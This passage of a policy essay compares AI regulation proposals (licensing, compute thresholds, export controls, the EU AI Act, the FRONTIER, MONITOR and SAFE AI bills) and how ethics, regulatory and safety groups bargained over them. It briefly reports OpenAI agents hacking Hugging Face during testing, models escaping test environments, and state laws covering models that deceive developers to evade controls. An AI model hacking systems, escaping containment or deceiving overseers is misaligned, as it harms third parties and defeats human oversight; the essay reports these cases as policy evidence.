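The remaining companies would also become more powerful. If meeting the licence conditions costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Concentration can also harm safety. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that with several developers, one may notice a fault that another has missed, and that a mistake by one of many is likely to do less damage than a mistake by a dominant company. They also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that highly concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to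 capture their regulators.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described a recent case of such lobbying. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In Hashim's view, the draft arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This case supports the fear that developers will water down the rules, but not the other common fear that leading companies want strict licences to keep out rivals, because Anthropic was asking for weaker rules.

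Governments could abuse licensing too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials would use approvals to punish companies they dislike. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. R Street, which also favours free markets, concluded that the government had in effect found a kill switch. The White House had earlier set up a safety review for frontier models, which it said was voluntary and not a licensing scheme.

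The episode is nearly as strong an argument for a licensing law as against one. The government stopped the models without such a law, and a statute could at least require officials to publish their criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections anyway. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

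It also matters which officials hold the power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how governments are moving from "safety" towards "security" in their treatment of AI models, and away from the debate and disclosure that people expect in ordinary politics. Civil-rights groups would struggle to monitor a licensing office that worked this way.

Better design can settle this conflict only if the licence is meant to ensure that someone tests dangerous models. Concentration is then a side effect, which lawmakers can reduce by paying for small companies' tests or enforcing competition law more strictly. If the licence is meant to reduce the number of developers, it works by concentrating development, so better design can't remove the conflict. The single international laboratory that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 is the extreme case, though it would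 concentrate power in an international body instead of a private company.

### Compute thresholds and use-based rules

A law also has to define which systems it covers. Consider a small classifier that a company trains to predict which job applicants its managers will like. It has 10,000 parameters and learns from 100,000 past applications, going through them 100 times. Compare it with a frontier model that has 1 trillion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

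compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of examples processed

The classifier needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP and the frontier model about 3 × 10^26. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which the frontier model exceeds. The classifier is below the threshold by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

| System | Use-based rule on hiring | Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
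|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | Applies | Does not apply |
| Frontier model during its developer's own tests | Does not apply | Applies |
| Frontier model that an employer uses to rank applicants | Applies, to protect applicants | Applies, to prevent catastrophe |

A law with only the compute threshold would not cover the classifier, even if the classifier rejected every woman who applied. The hiring rule alone would not have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing and no employer was using them. Even both rules together would not cover the drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, because it was not a hiring tool and used far too little compute to reach the threshold.

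*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) generally favors regulating uses of AI. Systems that score people for jobs, loans or tenancies raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model might write children's stories one day and legal documents the next. These uses have almost nothing in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm. A compute threshold could miss a small misinformation bot and include a harmless climate model. The FRONTIER Act would probably exclude the climate model, because its threshold applies only to foundation models, which developers train for many purposes.

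Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and Barocas cite EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. An AI developer could similarly train a model to just below the threshold and make up the difference in other ways.

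They would still accept technical triggers if a rule about uses is impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the trigger's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that AI's potential to help cause an engineered pandemic may justify such a trigger. They also discuss facial recognition, which some scholars want to ban outright because of the danger to privacy. The ethics camp therefore has its own reasons to target a technology it considers dangerous enough.

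The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules about how AI is used can be more onerous than rules about models, although supporters of use-based rules often present them as the lighter option. It reasoned that customers who face compliance costs may decide not to use AI at all. But it also considered models a poor target for regulation, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power available to run it.

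A law can use both triggers, as the EU's AI Act does, so this conflict is mainly a design problem. It becomes more serious when legislators have the votes for only one trigger, or when they give a regulator both jobs but only enough money for one.

### How much proof should a law require?

The signatories of the open-weights letter wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". People who work on biased hiring software can meet that standard by pointing to rejected applicants, but people who fear an AI-designed pandemic can't meet it before one happens.

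Waiting for documented harm lets lawmakers find out what goes wrong in practice and keeps them from restricting a useful product because of a mistaken forecast. But Curl and Rozenshtein observe that under this approach victims suffer first and then have to seek compensation through a slow and expensive legal process. Many can't afford a lawyer, or have individually lost too little to justify a lawsuit. The ethics camp therefore has good reason to want some rules that apply before anyone is harmed, such as a required bias test before an employer starts using a hiring system.

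Acting early also has costs. Suppose regulators delay the release of 100 models for testing, at a cost of $200 million per model, or $20 billion in all. If one of the models would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage, and the tests have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the delays prevent $500 billion of damage on average. But if there is only a 1 per cent chance that one of the 100 is that dangerous, the delays prevent $5 billion of damage on average, a quarter of what they cost. Whether someone supports the rule can therefore depend on how likely they think it is that one of the models is that dangerous.

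Tests of what a model can do provide evidence of danger before a disaster. Anthropic wants them to be compulsory. The signatories of the open letter supported rigorous evaluation but did not call for a legal requirement. Wang and Barocas doubt that anyone can predict harm by testing a general-purpose model without knowing who will use it and how. They therefore object to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Their objection is strongest for bias, which depends heavily on the setting. It is weaker for hacking, since a model that can break into a realistic test network has already shown much of the ability that regulators worry about.

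Lawmakers face a logical conflict here only if they apply one standard of proof to every rule. They could require documented harm before banning a product that its maker can withdraw, but accept test results as enough reason to delay releasing a product that nobody could recall.

### Monitoring, privacy and access to chips

Regulators looking for large training runs can start with the chips. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for designing AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that leading factories use to print them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already measure each customer's use for billing. US administrations have tried to make these companies check the identity of foreign customers and report unusually large projects.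 A cloud company can also cut off a customer immediately, so this kind of control is quicker than a trade restriction.

The threat to privacy depends on what officials can see. If a cloud company reports that a customer ran 20,000 chips for three months, officials learn little about any individual. More detailed tracking could expose trade secrets, and officials could cut off companies for political reasons. Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by limiting reports to totals and requiring a court order for anything further.

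Monitoring what people type into a chatbot is far more intrusive, because they write about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. Even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users. If the police treated everyone flagged as a suspect, they would repeat the Dutch tax authority's mistake on a larger scale. A careful attacker could avoid the detector by running an open-weight model at home.

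Design can only reduce this conflict, because searching conversations for signs of an attack requires some person or program to examine them. But governments can sometimes monitor a different step in an attack. Wang and Barocas trace the path from a harmful idea to a biological weapon, and note that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. Screening orders for dangerous biological materials affects far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations. Screening may become less effective if AI finds ways to make weapons from ordinary supplies, and it doesn't address hacking.

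Export controls raise a question of fairness between countries. Anthropic wants the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, mainly because it fears what an authoritarian government could do with the world's strongest AI. It also says the controls would make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of US law. But Curl and Rozenshtein count chip controls among the bluntest tools, because the controls restrict medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons work. The controls may also push companies to do more with fewer chips, which could explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency.

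A US rule of January 2025 showed how many countries such controls could affect. It gave 18 close allies nearly free access to advanced chips and set limits for most other countries, including India and Kenya. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department began to withdraw the rule that May. In December, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. Because the fee does not make the chips any safer, it will now be harder to persuade poorer countries to accept limits for the sake of safety.

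In most poor countries, the price of chips and electricity probably restricts AI development more than any export limit. People there depend on models that others have trained, often open-weight ones that they can adapt to local languages. If rich countries restricted both chips and open weights, these people would find it harder both to train their own models and to adapt existing ones. Supervised access to shared data centres and exemptions for small orders would meet many of these needs, so better-designed controls could resolve most of this conflict. But no exemption could satisfy a government that wants to train its own frontier model without foreign supervision, because the controls exist to prevent that.

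### One regulator's time

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, arguing that such a requirement is only as strong as the office that does the testing. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release their models anyway if it missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would hardly delay them.

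Suppose a regulator has 60 examiners who each work 48 weeks a year, or 2,880 weeks in total. Reviewing a frontier model takes 60 of these weeks, and inspecting a company's hiring software takes 6. If developers release 24 frontier models in a year, the reviews take half the regulator's time and leave enough for 240 hiring inspections. If they release 48, the regulator has no time for inspections. It could stop enforcing the law on bias without anyone deciding that it should, because model reviews have a deadline and a rejected applicant's complaint may not.

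A regulator might put frontier models first because a single failure could be enormous and hardly anyone outside the companies can test for it. It might instead put hiring inspections first because the harm is already happening, and New York City's poor record shows what happens when too few people look for it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a high chance of getting caught deters offenders much more than a severe penalty. A regulator that inspects 10 employers out of 50,000 will therefore deter very few of them, however large its fines.

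Governments can ease the shortage by dividing the work. US agencies for employment, medicine and consumer protection already have legal powers over much of what AI does in their fields, and they know those fields well. A new regulator could concentrate on frontier models. This would stop one office's deadlines from crowding out another's inspections, but the agencies would still compete for the same budget and for the few engineers willing to work for a government salary.

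Outside auditors could also do some of the testing. The White House's "SI Force", a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The developers will pay the auditors, but government staff will still have to check whether the auditors have been too lenient. Money could do more to solve this conflict than any of the others between the camps. Fees on frontier developers could pay for the reviews of their work, as long as the law protected a separate budget for enforcing the rules on discrimination.

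### How far careful scoping helps

Supporters of strict rules often reply that most of these conflicts disappear if the rules cover only the few most dangerous systems. Anthropic backs proposals to test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Tse and colleagues likewise restrict their framework to open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening other developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers use concrete, testable criteria to decide whether they can release weights safely, and defer release if they can't.

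Limiting strict rules to certain systems works well for most AI. A university that publishes a small translation model should not need a licence, and no serious safety argument requires one. Scoping the rules also lets lawmakers combine compute thresholds with use-based rules and require different levels of proof for different dangers. It works less well for open weights and licensing, because people disagree most about the systems that the strict rules still cover.

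To restrict open weights for dangerous models, lawmakers have to define "dangerous". They could cover any model above a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. As training becomes cheaper, more and more ordinary models will reach that level, and a rule that affected three companies at first might eventually affect hundreds. Lawmakers could instead cover only models close to the current frontier, which would keep the number of companies affected small. But then a model that was too dangerous to publish this year would become legal to publish once better models overtook it, even though it could still help an attacker just as much.

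The second approach makes sense if defenders use the delay. Software companies can fix the flaws that a new model finds, perhaps within the four to seven months that AISI measured, before a similar open model appears. For biological weapons, the delay would have to last until better vaccines, screening and other defences were ready, which could take many years. Meanwhile, small companies and poorer countries would have to use weaker models or rent the best ones from their developers.

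National rules also have limited reach, because a foreign developer can publish weights that a domestic one has to keep secret. Anthropic accepts that testing would need to be global and include China. But even within the United States, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review misses the models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

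A narrow licensing law would spare most companies its costs but would not spread power at the frontier. The regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen developers, all with large legal departments and staff it might want to hire. Such close contact makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator and for officials to single out one company, as happened to Anthropic in June, when the government acted against two of its models.

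Exemptions protect small developers only while they stay small. A startup that wants to challenge the leading companies has to cross the threshold, and then it needs the same licence they do, with much less money to pay for it. Public funding for its tests and a quick appeal to an independent court would help. But if the regulator refuses the licence because it thinks too many companies are already competing at the frontier, the startup cannot join them.

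## What happened when laws and coalitions tried to combine the three concerns?

Legislators usually settle disputes over licences, open weights and standards of proof together, in packages. Each group accepts clauses it dislikes to get others it wants, and later governments decide which clauses to enforce, postpone or repeal. The EU's AI Act, a US executive order, a British testing institute and several bills in Congress were all packages of this kind, and some lasted better than others.

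### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with hiring software, credit scores and police cameras in mind. The draft regulated uses of AI and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament was still preparing its own version, and the EU "scrambled" to address generative models, in the words of CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves, partly because they hoped to have successful developers of their own. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

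The ethics camp's clearest gain was a list of prohibited uses. The Act bans harmful scoring of people by their social behaviour, indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. Police may not rely on a personality profile alone when using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime.

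The regulatory camp got a full set of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and welfare. Providers must test and document their systems, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most such systems, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The Dutch tax authority's risk model would almost certainly count as high-risk.

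The late additions on general-purpose models mattered most to the existential-risk camp. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the model's training data, a requirement the ethics camp had wanted.

All three camps also made concessions. Police can still use live facial recognition in public to look for abducted people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes, and the Act does not cover national security. Providers can judge for themselves whether a system in a sensitive field does too minor a task to count as high-risk, unless the system profiles people. Developers of the largest models do not need a licence. In February 2025 the Commission also announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a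 separate directive to help victims prove that an AI system had harmed them.

The sharpest dispute between the camps came after the Act had passed. Between late 2024 and July 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the code's third draft, published in March 2025, required developers to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It listed discrimination and other threats to rights as risks that developers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that they had never meant such assessments to be voluntary.

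The final code gave the protesters part of what they wanted. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but developers must also look for others, and the harms they must consider include harm to fundamental rights. The developer still judges whether a threat to rights is serious enough to count as systemic, so a company that doesn't want to examine its model for bias can easily avoid doing so.

The narrower list was defensible because discrimination depends heavily on how people use a model, small models discriminate too, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses already cover hiring, credit and welfare. However, that defense relied on the high-risk rules taking effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

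| Part of the Act | Original start | Start under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

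The delay therefore affected the part of the Act that the ethics and regulatory camps relied on most, but not the part written for frontier models. Public authorities have even longer. Under the Act as adopted, high-risk systems they already use need not comply until August 2030, unless someone significantly changes them. A welfare office scoring families in 2026 could lawfully continue for four years without meeting the new requirements, though data-protection and equality law would still apply.

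Industry and several governments had pressed for the delay, and the standards were late, so it would be wrong to blame the existential-risk camp. The negotiators also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which is a present harm. But the EU's experience shows that rules for all three camps can pass in one statute and still take effect at different times. Rules for high-risk uses need standards, inspectors and changes in thousands of organisations, whereas the duties on the largest models fall on a few companies, most of which had already written safety policies.

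### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered more subjects than the AI Act but had a much weaker legal basis. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results. The order also directed agencies to issue guidance against discrimination in tenant screening, federal contractors' hiring and public benefits, and to write principles for protecting workers. In March 2024 the White House budget office added rules for the government's own AI. Agencies had to test any system that affected people's rights or safety, check those that affected rights for discrimination, and generally stop using any system that did not comply by December 2024.

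Biden's order could be broad partly because it did not need a vote in Congress, so the three camps did not have to bargain with each other or with the companies' allies there. A president can direct federal agencies, but can impose duties on private companies only under an existing law. Biden required the reports on large models under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was meant to secure supplies for national defence. The next president could also revoke the order without Congress, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

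Some of the order's contents survived. The budget office's new April 2025 rules kept testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" federal systems, but dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up shortly after the order, became CAISI in June 2025 and continued to test models. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in frontier laws in California and New York, in an Illinois bill and in a draft federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a 2026 comparison of these texts.

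The existential-risk camp therefore kept more of the order than the ethics camp did, although the new administration favoured neither. Officials who cared about national security had their own reasons to want tests for hacking and biological weapons. Work on discrimination had no comparable support in an administration that was ending diversity programmes across the government.

### Britain's institute changes its name

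The UK government created an institution instead of a law. It launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and also for effects on society such as biased outputs and damage to privacy. The ethics camp had only a small place at that month's AI Safety Summit, but the institute's research plans included its concerns, at least formally.

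It lost much of that share in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the interior ministry to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore kept some present harms in its remit but dropped harms to equality, which the police do not usually deal with.

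The institute continued its research on loss of control, and its tests now provide some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. The government could also reasonably point out that Britain already had an equality regulator and a data-protection regulator, but neither has the institute's access to frontier models before release. Anyone wanting to know whether a new model treated job applicants fairly now had to wait until employers were using it.

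Lawyers and consumer advocates had gained the least from the start. The institute can't order a company to hand over a model, fix it or withhold it, and it relies on agreements with developers for access. No statute defined its remit, so ministers could remove a subject from it without asking Parliament.

The international meetings that began with the British summit made a similar shift, moving away from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS. So the narrower agenda did not even guarantee that governments would keep discussing catastrophic risks.

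### The June draft: audits for state powers

In the United States, the hardest bargaining has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. While Congress passed little, states wrote their own rules on hiring software, chatbots, training data and frontier models. Technology companies complained about following different rules in each state. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Supporters tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

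On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two other members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

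The offer to the existential-risk camp was substantial. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months, and give that auditor unredacted documents. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. Federal officials could order an extra audit after a serious incident. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

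The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the draft was stronger than state law in some respects and weaker in others. A developer would have to report a serious incident even if it had harmed nobody. This requirement might have covered the Hugging Face hack, which California officials said fell below the threshold in SB 53. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. It also gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois had chosen 72 hours.

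The ethics camp stood to lose more. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarks. The Forum's list of what the new federal transparency reports would cover includes a model's intended uses, restrictions and risks, but not its training data. Artists and bias researchers would have lost a source of information in exchange for an audit about mass casualties.

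State laws on discrimination were also at some risk. The draft protected laws on the use of AI, so in principle a state could still regulate hiring software. But many state laws, including Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, put duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their systems. A developer could have argued in court that a requirement to test for bias before release regulated development rather than use, and it was unclear how judges would rule.

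The bill did include a clause for workers, which would require employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, estimate the share of job losses it caused, and describe any retraining they had offered. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union still answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The clause would only give workers notice of layoffs that a state legislature might act to prevent.

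### A coalition against one clause

Groups from all three camps opposed the preemption clause, though they disagreed about the rest of the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still rejected the bargain, arguing that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

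Consumer advocates objected to more of the draft. The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that the draft would create a weak, convoluted system of regulation and do nothing for people's data, finances, livelihoods or communities.

On 18 June more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, asked Congress to reject the bill (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). In their letter, they conceded that the draft had worthwhile provisions, including its transparency rules for the largest developers, but said that Congress could pass these separately (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They asked for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed,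 instead of a ceiling on state rules. They warned that a ceiling would tie states' hands "through the most consequential years this technology will ever have" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

Either side of the older quarrel could accept that phrase. Neither someone who expects superintelligence soon nor someone fighting biased tenant screening would want state safety laws suspended for three years. They could defend the same state powers while planning to use them for different purposes.

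The bill's supporters replied that a model trained in California is available in every state, so 50 sets of rules for training it make little sense, and that a federal agency can hire specialists and see classified intelligence that a state cannot. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, took much of this seriously. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The June letter called on Congress to reject the draft, but Bullock wanted Congress to fix it.

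### What the rewrite changed

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It kept the safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, and would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The bill would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic risks it regulated. States could still make laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing.

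This satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* attributes the group's change of mind to honest negotiation. A sponsor has reason to describe it that way, but the text did change. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

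The safety groups had reason to hesitate because the narrower clause targeted laws they had helped to pass. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the July bill would have displaced. The ethics camp had faced most of the uncertainty about preemption in June, but after the rewrite the existential-risk camp would bear most of the remaining losses, exchanging three state laws for one federal law.

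The FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's layoff-notice clause for workers. It updated only the parts of the draft that concerned commerce, and the clause is missing from the sponsors' summary in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, praised the bill for covering only the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called it only an imperfect first step, but wanted something that could pass. Narrowing the bill made it easier to agree on, partly because it offered less to people whose main concern was work or discrimination. Even so, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee.

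Anthropic's leaked October draft on preemption protected state child safety laws much as the FRONTIER Act did, but it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording was not precise enough and would change.

### Two letters in one week

By September the Senate was working on its own bill. Stan (2026) reported on 14 September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but that the draft would also override state AI laws. Two days later 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a joint letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published.

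They demanded that a federal law include, at a minimum, standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a strong federal floor that left states free to go further. The signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

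Some consumer groups had moved a long way since 2023. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed a warning that leading AI models pose catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. In return, the safety groups asked Congress to preserve state powers that would protect far more than frontier safety. If Congress agreed, a state could keep its laws on hiring software or children's chatbots even if no federal law mentioned them.

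The letter does not mention discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, which are the ethics camp's central concerns. It mentions chatbot safety for children and protection for whistleblowers only as other measures that deserve attention. The main civil-rights organisations and trade unions did not sign it. Consumer and family groups joined a campaign about catastrophic risk and gained a useful guarantee for the states.

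Nine civil-rights, housing and consumer groups had written to Senate leaders on 14 September about the waivers for financial firms' AI test projects. Common Cause and others said that a waiver might, for example, let a lender ignore a customer's complaint that a home valuation was racially biased, or stop collecting the data on race that regulators need to detect mortgage discrimination. It might also let a lender sell only expensive loans in areas with many Black and Latino applicants and reserve better ones for white areas. The groups also objected that an agency could favour some companies over their more responsible competitors.

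The second example is the most worrying for anyone who wants audits. An auditor can't compare how a lender treats Black and white applicants if the lender is allowed not to record their race. The September coalition's demand for independent audits would not have solved this, because its letter was about advanced AI models and their developers, not mortgage data.

Common Cause is the only organisation on both lists, which suggests that two largely separate networks were lobbying the Senate in the same week. The small overlap is weak evidence of hostility between them, because the letters concerned different bills and organisations with few policy staff don't sign every letter they agree with. The civil-rights letter also went to the leaders of the banking committee, whose work fair-lending groups follow closely.

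The civil-rights groups also found useful evidence in the safety debate, although the safety coalition's letter did not use the civil-rights groups' evidence. The groups cited the summer's escapes from test environments as a reason not to relax the rules for tests in finance. The comparison is loose, since a model's escape from a hacking exercise is weak evidence of whether a mortgage program will discriminate. But it shows that the groups were following the safety debate.

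Members of both networks signed a letter to Congress about AI and workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute. The signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Action Network, which had both signed the civil-rights letter, as well as the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and ARI. The research institute Data & Society and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also signed. Groups from the ethics and existential-risk camps can evidently support the same letter when it is about jobs, so the small overlap in September was probably due more to the subjects of the bills than to any refusal to cooperate.

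### The bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues reported that none would displace stronger state laws.

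| Proposal | Who examines the models | Effect on state law | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Licensed private auditors | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent auditors | Displaces laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Leaves stronger laws in force | Democratic |
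| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with government approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in force | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Leaves stronger laws in force | Two Democrats, one Republican |

The September letter's three demands had mixed success in the three bills. The SAFE AI Act would make models meet safety standards set by the government, but the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards, so it falls short of the first demand. Two of the bills rely on independent organisations, while the third would have government staff do the testing. Only the demand for a floor appears in all three bills, and it is also the one that unions, consumer groups and safety groups had supported in June.

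Dropping preemption may have lost the sponsors Republican votes. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, did not formally sponsor the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking. Preemption had been one of the main things the earlier bills offered to members who worried about a patchwork of state rules, but there are other possible explanations for Obernolte's absence. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, supports a floor because it leaves her state free to write its own safeguards, as she explains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States' rights are an old Republican cause, so a floor could attract some Republicans even as it loses others.

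The existential-risk camp gained most from the SAFE AI Act. Under it, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in practice, ban fully automated AI research. In 2023, campaign groups such as Control AI were making proposals of this kind, but no member of either party in Congress had put one into a bill.

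Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no duty in any of the bills to prevent discrimination, protect workers or settle ordinary consumer complaints. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The act's liability rule could still help some victims, because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule seems well suited to a company whose computers an AI agent has hacked. A job applicant rejected by a biased program would have a harder time, because the employer intended the program to reject people and the developer might argue that the employer chose how to use it.

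One Senate proposal at least names both kinds of concern. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Principles are easier to combine than statutory duties, and they don't yet require a decision about which agency would pay for inspectors.

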